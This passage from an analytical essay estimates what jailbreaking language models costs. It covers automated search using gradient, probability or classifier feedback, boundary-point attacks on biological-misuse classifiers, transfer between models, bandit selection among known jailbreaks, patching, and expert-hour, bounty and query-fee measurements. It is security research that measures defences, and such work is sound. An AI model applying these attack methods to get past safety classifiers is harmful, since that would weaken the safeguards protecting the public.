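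*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that most automated red-teaming methods share. The software proposes inputs, scores the results, keeps the best, and uses them to propose new inputs. The methods differ mainly in the signal they use for scoring.

| Signal | Access it requires | How a search uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The model's weights | Estimates which small changes to the input would make a harmful reply more probable, then tests them |
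| Token probabilities | A service that returns them | Keeps changes that raise the probability of a harmful reply |
| Text replies | An ordinary account | Has a person or another model read or grade each reply and revise the input |
| "Blocked" or "not blocked" | An ordinary account on a service with a safety classifier | Keeps changes that get past the classifier more often |

Gradients are not always the most useful signal, even though they carry the most information. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but an attacker has to replace whole tokens, so the estimate is often wrong. Nasr and colleagues note that one standard gradient attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise an addition of 20 tokens. They consider current gradient methods unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text.

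Text replies are harder to turn into a score. A plain verdict of "refused" gives a search little guidance, so researchers have tried to get more information from each reply. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) has a judge model grade replies on several dimensions. The grades determine whether the search revises an attempt, changes its strategy or starts again. Nasr and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes attacks and its weights change in response to the scores.

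"Blocked" or "not blocked" is the poorest signal in the table. If a classifier blocks an input with probability b, its verdict carries

h(b) = −b·log₂ b − (1 − b)·log₂(1 − b)

bits. That is one bit when b is a half but only 0.011 bits when the classifier blocks 999 inputs in 1,000. An attacker facing a strict classifier therefore learns almost nothing from most queries.

In 2025 many researchers thought this signal was too weak for an automated attack on the best-defended systems. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) states that no black-box method could produce universal jailbreaks (ones that work across a wide range of harmful requests) for large frontier models. If so, attackers would have to develop these jailbreaks on open models and hope they also worked on the frontier models.

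*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on the classifiers that guarded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 against biological misuse. The team, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, carried out the attacks in November 2025. The only feedback their search received was whether the classifier had flagged each query. It took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. On dangerous biology questions that the search had not used, the average score for harmful detail, excluding empty replies, rose from 0 to 26 per cent for Claude and from 0 to 76 per cent for GPT-5. Follow-up questions raised Claude's score to 68 per cent.

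The attack still depended on human work. Davies and colleagues used a separate jailbreak, found by hand, to get past the main model's refusals, and developing the search method took them months. They also worked from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. Even so, the attack succeeded with only one bit of feedback per query. On a simpler test classifier, their search finished in 25,000 to 30,000 queries, while random guessing did not succeed during the experiment.

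### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimated how much feedback helps an attacker. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several open models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 families. The attacks aimed to extract an operator's hidden instructions, jailbreak the model, or recover text that developers had tried to make a model forget. An attack took about a thousand queries when the attacker could see only the answer. Showing token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

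They also estimated I, the number of bits that each query leaks about the property the attacker wants to know, and plotted it against the number of queries, N, on logarithmic axes. For adaptive attacks, which revise each attempt based on earlier replies, the fitted slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leak halves the number of queries. For attacks that only reworded a request repeatedly, the slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26.

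To explain the pattern, Kaneko and Baldwin offer a theorem. It states that an attacker who tolerates an error probability of ε needs at least

log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the most that any single query can leak. If this were true, a developer could work out a guaranteed minimum cost of attack from the information the service reveals. However, the theorem is false.

Suppose the attacker wants to know a yes-or-no fact, both answers are equally likely, and the reply reveals the answer outright, so it carries one bit. For an error probability of one in a billion, the formula gives a minimum of 30 queries, but the attacker needs only one and makes no error.

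The formula also fails for noisy signals. In the lock with unreliable clicks, if a digit is as likely to be right as wrong, each try carries 0.029 bits. To reach an error probability of 1 in 1,500, the formula gives a minimum of about 360 tries. The thief's method takes 90 on average, and 250 tries decided by majority would also be accurate enough.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start from Fano's inequality, a standard result that for a yes-or-no property T gives

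N·I ≥ H(T) − h(ε).

H(T) is the attacker's initial uncertainty, which is at most one bit, and h(ε) is the uncertainty that the tolerated error leaves. The right-hand side of the inequality therefore never exceeds one, so the inequality never requires more than 1/I queries, however small ε is. Kaneko and Baldwin observe that the error term is smaller than log₂(1/ε) and conclude that N·I must be at least log₂(1/ε). But the error term is subtracted, so it follows only that N·I ≥ H(T) − log₂(1/ε). For any ε below a half, the right-hand side of this bound is negative, so any number of queries satisfies it. The NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper contains the same theorem and proof.

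A different bound in the same paper does hold. If the attacker has to identify one of K equally likely possibilities, Fano's inequality gives

N ≥ [(1 − ε)·log₂ K − 1] / I.

An attacker who learns one bit per query needs at least 126 queries to recover a random 128-bit string with a 1 per cent chance of error. This minimum grows with the amount the attacker has to learn but hardly changes as the tolerated error shrinks.

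Kaneko and Baldwin are right that an attacker with a noisy signal needs more queries to be more certain, and that the number grows with log(1/ε). But the rate depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, not mutual information. D measures how quickly evidence builds up for the true answer over the false one. In their proof that an attacker can achieve this growth rate, they use the divergence but call it mutual information. For the unreliable clicks, D is 0.117 bits, and log₂(1,500)/0.117 gives the 90 tries. When a reply reveals the answer outright, D is infinite, so one query is enough.

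Even a correct bound on inference would not bound jailbreaks, because inferring a property differs from causing an output. In the flat model, every input has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the output, so an attacker who knew everything about the model would still need a million attempts on average. An attacker who copies a working jailbreak from a website may succeed on the first query, before the target has leaked any information.

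The slope near −1 is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks. In the jailbreak experiments, a moderation tool decided from the reply whether the attack had succeeded, so the text of the reply already determines the result and adding token probabilities cannot give more information about it. The estimate of I can still rise if attacks succeed more often, or if the extra data make success easier for the estimating software to predict.

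An attacker who learns nothing can produce a similar slope. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the attacker needs about 1/p attempts, and each result carries h(p) bits. When p rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 30, the number of attempts falls 33-fold and the information per attempt rises 18-fold, which gives a slope of about −1.2.

The comparison between the two types of attack is more convincing. When a service showed more information, attackers who used it needed far fewer queries, while attackers who ignored it did not benefit. This held across seven models and three tasks, so hiding token probabilities and reasoning will probably slow attacks that use them. The size of the effect is less certain. Kaneko and Baldwin stopped each attack at 2,000 queries, so their results don't cover harder targets. One of their two adaptive attacks was also a gradient method, which normally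 uses the model's weights as well as what the service displays.

### An earlier bound for classifiers

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) contains a correct theorem of this type. It concerns classifiers, such as programs that label images, and attackers who make small changes to inputs to cause mistakes. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the training data or the random choices made in training. Each query returns one of two labels. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker almost always cause at least half as many mistakes as someone who knows the classifier completely.

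Their lower bound comes from a counting argument. An attacker who asks q yes-or-no questions can receive at most 2^q different sets of answers, and so can end up with at most 2^q different attacks. Suppose any one attack works on at most a share v of the classifiers that training might have produced. Together the attacks then cover at most a share 2^q·v. If the attacker is to fail with probability at most κ, this has to be at least 1 − κ, so

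q ≥ log₂[(1 − κ)/v].

If each attack works on at most one in a billion possible classifiers, an attacker with a 1 per cent failure rate needs at least 30 queries. If one attack works on a fifth of them, the lower bound falls to between two and three queries. Keeping the attacker from knowing which classifier is in use acts like a secret key, but it gives almost no protection when one attack works on many classifiers.

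Głuch and Urbanke calculated the bound for two artificial tasks. For a method that labels each point by copying its nearest training example, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of training examples. For a simple neural network that separates two spheres, it grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. These results concern causing an error, so they avoid the confusion between inference and output. But they cover toy problems, and linear growth is slow by cryptographic standards. If the attacker needed one query per training example, a million examples would provide only about 20 bits of security.

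### Defences that had looked strong

Testing a defence against a fixed list of old jailbreaks measures its resistance to an attacker who never adapts. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for a user. The defences included extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that depended on a secret.

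Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, and 71 per cent against one filter.

Knowing how a defence works also helped attackers. One of the secret-based checks runs the model twice and looks for suspicious similarities between the runs. Searches succeeded 76 per cent of the time without using knowledge of this design and 95 per cent of the time with it. Cryptography assumes that only the key is secret, so by its standards the 95 per cent figure is the relevant one.

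People were still better attackers than automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

These results are strong evidence against the original claims, but they don't measure a work factor. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work that would take. They add that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors should not count as secure in the cryptographic sense.

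### Spreading the cost of discovery

An attacker may search for a long time and then use the result many times. The average cost of a harmful answer is

F/U + c/s,

where F is the cost of discovering the attack, U is the number of harmful answers anyone obtains with it, c is the cost of one attempt, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose discovery costs $10,000, an attempt costs one cent, and one attempt in five succeeds, which is roughly the rate at which Hughes and colleagues' successful inputs worked again.

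| Harmful answers obtained | Average cost of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000.05 |
| 100 | $100.05 |
| 10,000 | $1.05 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.06 |

The cost never falls below c/s, which is five cents here, but each user's share of the discovery cost soon becomes negligible. Spreading the discovery work over a million uses reduces each user's share by 20 bits. A developer who reports only how long it took to find a jailbreak is reporting F, which may be very different from the cost to the thousandth person who uses that jailbreak.

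Password security has the same problem. A thief who steals a website's list of one-way password hashes can hash every likely password once, save the results in a table, and look up each account's hash in it. At a billion hashes a second, computing a table of ten billion likely passwords takes ten seconds, and the thief can reuse the table on any other website that uses the same hash function.

The standard remedy is a salt, a random value that the website stores beside each password and mixes in before hashing. A table for one salt is useless for any other, so the thief has to repeat the ten seconds of work for every account, which takes about 116 days for a million accounts. The salt stops the thief from sharing work between accounts, which reduces U to 1 in the formula. It doesn't have to be secret, and it doesn't protect an account from a thief who wants only that one.

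A hosted language model normally has no equivalent of a salt. Its users share the same weights and classifiers, so a jailbreak that one person discovers will usually work for everyone else. A developer might try to imitate a salt by training separate copies of the model with different random choices, hoping that each copy would have different weaknesses.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, ran an experiment that shows how well this might work. They took models with a billion weights that other researchers had trained on 25 different collections of text, using three random seeds for each collection. (The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data.) They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, which made 150 models, and sampled 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They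 then compared pairs of models on how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

| What differed between the two models | Correlation between prompts' success rates | Success of the first model's most effective prompts on the second, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety training data | 0.984 | 99% |
| Random seed of the original training | 0.811 | 93% |
| Seed and training text | 0.779 | 92% |

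A new seed changed which prompts worked best. The best of 91 attack templates against a given model was also the best against its counterpart with a new seed in only 27 per cent of pairs. But an attacker doesn't need the best template. The most effective tenth of prompts worked only about 7 per cent less often on a model with a new seed, so an attacker who reused them would need about 7 per cent more attempts, or a tenth of a bit of extra work. To add that much work, the defender has to train the whole model again. Repeating only the safety training would take much less compute, but it made almost no difference.

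Larger models might differ more from one another. The prompts also came from public collections, and an input that a search has tuned to one model could be less likely to work on others. Chang and colleagues counted any reply that wasn't a refusal, which is easier to get than a useful harmful answer. Still, to work as a salt, new random seeds would have to make stored attacks nearly useless, and they fell far short of that.

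### Transfer between models

Attacks can also transfer between models from different developers, although less reliably. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak methods, built attacks on one model and tested them on others. The method that transferred best succeeded about 43 per cent of the time on average. The survey attributes this transfer to tendencies that language models share, such as continuing a reply the way it began.

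Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that whether a jailbreak transfers from one model to another depends on how strongly it works on the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. They increased the similarity by training the first model on the second one's replies to harmless questions, and attacks they developed on the retrained model then transferred better. A safety classifier may not prevent this preparation, because a service that blocks harmful requests would have little reason to block harmless questions.

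Transfer reduces the work an attack takes in two ways. It raises U, because an attacker can use one discovery against several models. It can also lower F, because an attacker can search on an open model, using its gradients and without risking an account, before sending anything to the real target.

An attack can transfer between requests as well as between models. Davies and colleagues ran some of their searches on a single harmful question and found that the resulting attacks also worked on questions about unrelated topics. An attacker can therefore use one search to get answers to many different questions. Davies and colleagues list the reason for this transfer as an open problem.

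### Choosing from a pool of known jailbreaks

Many jailbreaks are already published, so an attacker may not have to discover a new one, but still has to find out which one works on a given model. Trying each of n jailbreaks on each of T requests takes n·T queries. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, reduced this to about T by treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays between testing slot machines with unknown odds and using the one that seems best.

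The software picks one jailbreak for each request, sees whether it works, and adjusts its probability of picking that jailbreak again. Its regret is the gap between its success rate and that of the best single jailbreak in hindsight. For EXP3, one of the bandit algorithms tested, the worst-case average regret over T requests with n jailbreaks shrinks in proportion to √(n·ln n / T), so quadrupling the number of requests halves it. This guarantee holds whatever the order of the requests. A shortcut, testing every jailbreak on a few requests and keeping the most successful, can choose a poor one. When the requests were ordered to mislead it, the shortcut chose a jailbreak that worked 5 per cent of the time on one Llama model, while a bandit algorithm reached 67 per cent.

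Shukla and colleagues used 70 known jailbreaks and 15 open-weight models. Their main practice set had 9,036 requests, so trying every jailbreak on every request would have taken about 630,000 queries per model. After practising, the software attacked 1,239 new requests. When it could try up to five different jailbreaks per request, its success rate averaged 97 per cent across the models.

For comparison, 44 per cent of the requests succeeded with no jailbreak, and the most effective single jailbreak reached 73 per cent. The gain was more striking on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The jailbreak that did best on most other models worked only 6 per cent of the time there, while one bandit algorithm reached 49 per cent by finding less obvious choices. Even when Shukla and colleagues removed the 60 best jailbreaks from the pool, several algorithms succeeded about half the time with the remaining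 ten, compared with about 20 per cent for random choice. A developer who blocks only the best-known attacks may therefore gain less than expected.

The learned preferences also transferred to other models. Attacks using preferences learned on Google's Gemma 3 12B succeeded 87 per cent of the time on the larger Gemma 3 27B, two percentage points below those using preferences learned on the larger model itself. Attacks on a closed model, xAI's Grok, using preferences learned on a small Llama model succeeded only 21 per cent of the time. The Grok trial was small and its results varied with the model's settings and the time of day, so it is weak evidence about closed models in general.

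### Patches

A developer who discovers a jailbreak against a hosted model can retrain the model or update its classifiers, and the change reaches every user at once. If the patch works, s falls to nearly zero and attackers have to pay to find another jailbreak. The speed of the patch then limits U. Suppose attackers spend $10,000 to find a jailbreak and get 100 harmful answers a day from it. Discovery costs them $10 per answer if the developer blocks the jailbreak after ten days, and $100 per answer if the developer blocks it after one day.

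Attackers have a reason not to share jailbreaks. A jailbreak posted on a public forum gains users quickly, but the developer can read the forum too. A small group that keeps its method private may get more answers from it in the end, although unusual traffic could still reveal it to the developer.

*Rapid Response* (2024) tested how well developers could patch an attack after seeing only a few successful examples. It tested five defences against six types of attack. Each defence used a language model to generate many similar examples and learned to block the whole group. Most of the defences improved as they saw more examples. The tests also included altered versions of each attack, since real attackers would adapt to the patch. If a patch blocked only the exact text of a jailbreak, an attacker could get past it with a small change.

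A patch may also leave the attacker with part of the discovery work already done. F includes the work of inventing a search method and running it, and if a patch blocks one result, the attacker only has to run the search again. Davies and colleagues spent months developing their method, but repeating the search would take only the queries. They argue that the method exploits basic properties of classifiers and that a single patch can't fix it. Both companies reproduced the attack and began working on countermeasures. Davies and colleagues expect an effective defence to look for suspicious patterns across many queries, because the search triggers so many flags.

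Patches protect open-weight models much less. A developer can release a safer version but cannot change the copies people have downloaded. A jailbreak for an old copy keeps working indefinitely, so U has no limit and the discovery work per answer tends to zero. A company that runs an open model as a service can add its own classifier, but someone who runs the model at home can leave it out. Anyone with the weights and some technical skill can also retrain the model to stop refusing, much as Wolf and colleagues did to make their harmful stand-in, and then needs no jailbreak.

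## What attacks have cost in compute, money and expert hours

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token it processes, so one way to measure the compute an attack takes is to count operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this for the same three attacks on each of ten open models, including the four versions of Tulu 3. One attack uses gradients, one has another model revise the request after each refusal, and one picks from stock templates. The count covered the target, the model that revised the requests, and a judge model that graded every reply.

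Each result is a risk-compute curve, which plots the share of requests that the attack has broken against the average number of operations spent per request so far. The table gives the compute, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs), at which each curve reached 50 per cent. The tests used 200 harmful requests and allowed at most ten steps on each.

| Model | Gradient attack | Revising attack | Template attack |
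|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. Most of this increase comes from the model's size rather than better security. The largest model has 14 times as many weights, so each step of the attack takes about 14 times as much compute, and the attack needed only about 1.4 times as many steps.

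That division is too simple, because the judge uses the same amount of compute whichever model is under attack. It has 8 billion weights and reads about 2,000 tokens per step, which takes 32 TFLOPs. Using the average text lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, one step of the gradient attack, including the judge, takes about 45 TFLOPs on the smallest model and 219 on the largest, a factor of about 5. The remaining factor of 4 must come from extra steps. For an attacker who could recognise success without a judge, compute would rise nearly 60-fold from the smallest model to the largest, because each step would take 14 times as much and there would be 4 times as many steps. Some totals in the table are smaller than the compute for one step, presumably because some requests succeeded before the attack began.

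The judge also distorts the comparison between attacks, from which Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute and poorly against those that need little. The judge uses at least 90 per cent of the compute in a template step, so the compute per step hardly depends on the target. Total compute for the template attack rose only 2.8-fold from the smallest model to the largest, which means the number of steps must have risen about 2.5-fold. The gradient attack needed 4 times as many steps. These increases equal 1.3 bits and 2 bits of extra work, so the gap between the attacks is much narrower in steps than in total compute.

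Extra safety training raised the cost of the revising attack on Qwen3 by about 40 per cent, but it also let the gradient attack succeed on half the requests, a rate it had not reached on the ordinary version. Attack costs on the safety-trained model varied about fivefold between topics. Cybercrime was among the cheapest, so an average over all topics overstates the cost for someone who only wants malware.

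All these attacks took little computation. The attack on the largest Qwen2.5 model took about 400 trillion floating-point operations (2⁴⁸·⁵) per request. A single graphics card ran all ten gradient steps on the 200 requests in 3 to 10 hours, or one to three minutes per request.

Operation counts allow a fair comparison between attacks that run on different hardware, but they leave out human work. The template attack needs little compute partly because somebody else had already invented the templates. "Not reached" in the table means only that ten steps, the limit, were too few. An attacker can also optimise an attack on a smaller model than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised attacks on the half-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and sent them to an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, where the attacks succeeded on 15 per cent of the requests. Further optimisation on the small model hardly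 improved that figure.

### One expert's time

Attacks on the best-protected systems have required skilled people more than computing power. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts attacked each until they found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for one system, because a publicly known weakness still worked, and more than 7 hours for the other, which required a new jailbreak. That is about 40 times as long, or a difference of a little over 5 bits.

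The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These attacks got past refusals and drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

The 40-fold difference doesn't establish a trend. The institute names neither system, and the two may come from different companies. Each search time is also a single measurement and depends partly on luck. If an expert's chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour of searching, one search that took 7 hours is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with an average search time of anywhere from about 2 hours to about 280.

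The time an attack takes depends as much on the topic as on the system. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's tests, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have concentrated their safeguards on biology, and a safety classifier that screens for one kind of misuse may do nothing about the others. A developer who publishes only the time for biological misuse is therefore reporting the time for the hardest target.

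### Paying a crowd to attack

Anthropic has measured effort by offering rewards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a prototype that used safety classifiers to screen the inputs and outputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers invited 405 people to attack it, and 183 actively took part. Participants were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that answered all ten would earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

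Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. By a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no participant answered more than six, even over several reports. One report seemed to succeed, but it had exploited a software error that let users read up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. An attacker would use such an error, so the work an attack takes depends only partly on the classifier's strength.

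Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If every hour had the same chance of success, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours would mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that one takes more than about 1,570 hours on average. But a gifted attacker achieves far more in an hour than a beginner, so the average for the best attackers could be much lower. Anthropic paid $95,000 in all, about $20 an hour, which may not have attracted the best. The prototype was also unusually strict, refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so its results don't apply to a system that people could use.

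Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public demonstration of a more usable version in February 2025, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Because the demonstration lasted seven days, that participant can have spent at most 168 hours on it, so most of the 3,700 hours were spent by people who did not find the universal jailbreak.

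The demonstration also gives a rough market price for a universal jailbreak. On its third day, Anthropic offered $20,000 for the first one, and somebody claimed the money within the week. A buyer who offers a prize like this doesn't pay for failed attempts. A criminal would probably have to offer more, since many people who enter a public contest would refuse to sell to criminals.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have blocked successful attacks and investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers.

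In January 2026 Anthropic published results for a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compares four designs. Paid attackers tried to get each design to answer eight questions. In the paper, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The hours in the table are the attackers' own estimates.

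| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in full detail |
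| Final system, with a probe inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None, even at half the detail |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The rewards went up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as their strongest result, and the rates fall from the top of the table to the bottom. With so few discoveries, though, luck could explain much of the fall. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The evidence therefore leans towards a real improvement over the oldest design, but it doesn't show whether the final system is better than the two in between. Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two designs.

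Successful attackers of the oldest design needed 27 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. The prototype, a design of the same general type, had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but it was much stricter, which probably explains much of the difference. The time successful attackers took is more useful for estimating a work factor than the total time all attackers spent. It still somewhat understates the work an attacker should expect, because someone who hires a single expert can't know in advance whether that expert will succeed.

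### Prices from FAR.AI's leaderboard

Hughes and colleagues spent $866 on repeated sampling, with 10,000 attempts per request, but this only got them answers to a fixed list of requests. A universal jailbreak is more valuable because it also works on requests the attacker hasn't thought of yet. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, published estimates of the cost of finding universal jailbreaks for four flagship models.

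Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, began with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because a separate search against each model would have cost too much at this scale.

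Testing ran in stages to save money. In each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), an attack first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests and then on at least half of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in that domain, and those that worked on at least 75 per cent counted as universal jailbreaks. The average cost of a universal jailbreak is the total spending on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found.

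| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks among 500 attacks chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist | 0 |

The expert's choices were 12 times as likely as random ones to work universally on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. Experience therefore gave the expert an advantage of about 4 bits, but the prices in the table don't include the expert's time.

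The price also depends heavily on how one defines it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 as the price of a universal jailbreak for Grok in the cyber domain. An appendix to the technical report puts the cost for the same model and domain at $206. That estimate follows one attacker who needs one reliable jailbreak:

cost ≈ price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried before success.

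This attacker screens each candidate with 8 queries and tests the survivors with 103 in total, enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85 per cent from one of 75 per cent with reasonable confidence. If a share s of candidates passes the screen, testing takes an average of 8 + 95s queries per candidate. The calculation also adds a penalty when the successful attacks are close variants of one another, since ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas. Without the screen, the attacker pays $954. The same experiment gives prices of $24, $206 and $954 for one model in one domain, a 40-fold range that is as wide as the gap between the institute's two systems.

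The ranking stayed the same when Timm and colleagues changed the definition by varying its settings one at a time, with Grok always the cheapest model to break and Gemini the next cheapest. The comparison between models is therefore much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

The $14,000 minimum for the two models that withstood the attacks comes from the same rule that applies when a safety test finds no failures. If none of n random candidates works, an attacker should expect to try more than n/3 of them, and multiplying n/3 by the cost of testing each candidate gives the minimum. It applies only to an attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's collection. The appendix gives the same minimum, $14,200, for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which no attack qualified, although its formula includes each model's own price per query. The figure is therefore best read as a rough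 minimum for all twelve.

Grading errors probably made the weaker models look somewhat stronger than they were. When people checked 600 replies, the automatic graders had missed 24 per cent of the successful ones and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the rest. If those rates hold everywhere, an attack would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to score 75 per cent on average. In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect attack would score only about 67 per cent on average and would usually fail to qualify as a universal jailbreak. Finding no universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini in biology is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, although ten attacks did qualify there against the older Grok 4.3.

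Missed successes are a less likely explanation for the two models that appeared to resist the attacks. The same people read 200 randomly chosen replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two companies, and found no successful jailbreaks after a second check. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July, so the leaderboard's prices are partly out of date.

### Comparing the units

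Each unit leaves out some of what an attacker has to spend.

| Unit | Example | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 400 TFLOPs to break half the requests on a model with 7 billion weights | Machine work, on any hardware | Inventing the attack, and getting access to the model |
| One expert's time | 10 minutes for one system, over 7 hours for another | Skilled labour up to a success | The expert's training and tools, and differences between experts |
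| A crowd's total time | 3,700 hours for one universal jailbreak | How thoroughly people have tested a system | How long the successful person took |
| Queries | 198,000 attempts for one high-risk vulnerability | How much traffic the operator has a chance to notice | The price of a query and of a replacement account |
| Query fees | $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro | The bill from the model's provider | Labour and software |
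| Prize money | $20,000 for a universal jailbreak | A price at which someone was willing to sell | The extra that a criminal buyer would have to pay |

Labour is the main cost of attacking a well-protected system. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the institute's two jailbreaks cost about $17 and $700, and the 100-hour jailbreak in Anthropic's tests cost $10,000. A jailbreak only has to be found once, so if a thousand people use one that took 7 hours of expert work, that comes to about 25 seconds of work per person.

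Automation can replace labour with queries. After months of development, Davies and colleagues ran automated attacks that cost $330 in queries against Anthropic's classifiers and $210 against OpenAI's, using accounts exempt from bans.

### Why the cheapest tester sets the figure

None of these measurements is a lower bound on the work an attack takes, because somebody may later find a method that takes less. If one tester breaks a system in 7 hours and another later does it in 30 minutes, the work factor falls to 30 minutes. A third tester who fails for a month does not raise it, so the work factor of an unchanged system can only fall or stay the same.

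A long record of failed attacks makes it less likely that an easy attack exists, but how much less depends on who was trying. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme sent 569,000 queries to the design whose first classifier uses little compute, and found no attack that drew fully detailed answers to every question. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same design, with substantial effort and automated tools. An estimate of the work factor based on the programme alone would have been too high.

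Cryptography has the same problem in principle, since the security of AES is also a conjecture, but AES has a much larger margin. A method that made attacks a thousand times faster would remove only about 10 of its 128 bits of security. The same speedup would let an attacker break a system in 25 seconds that now takes an expert 7 hours. AES has also stayed the same for decades, while developers replace their models and classifiers every few months, so each new version starts with a short record of withstanding attacks.

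A real attacker may also need more or less compute, money or expert time than testers did. Testers often have advantages that a criminal lacks, such as protection from bans, a description of the defences, or a grader that recognises success. But a criminal may have more time, more money, or a stolen jailbreak. The testers' figures are most useful for comparing systems that the same testers attacked under the same conditions, as FAR.AI did.

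### The least protected model that can do the task

An attacker who wants an answer can get it from any model that knows it. If Cᵢ is the cost of breaking model i, the attacker's price for a task is

min Cᵢ, taken over all the models that can do the task.

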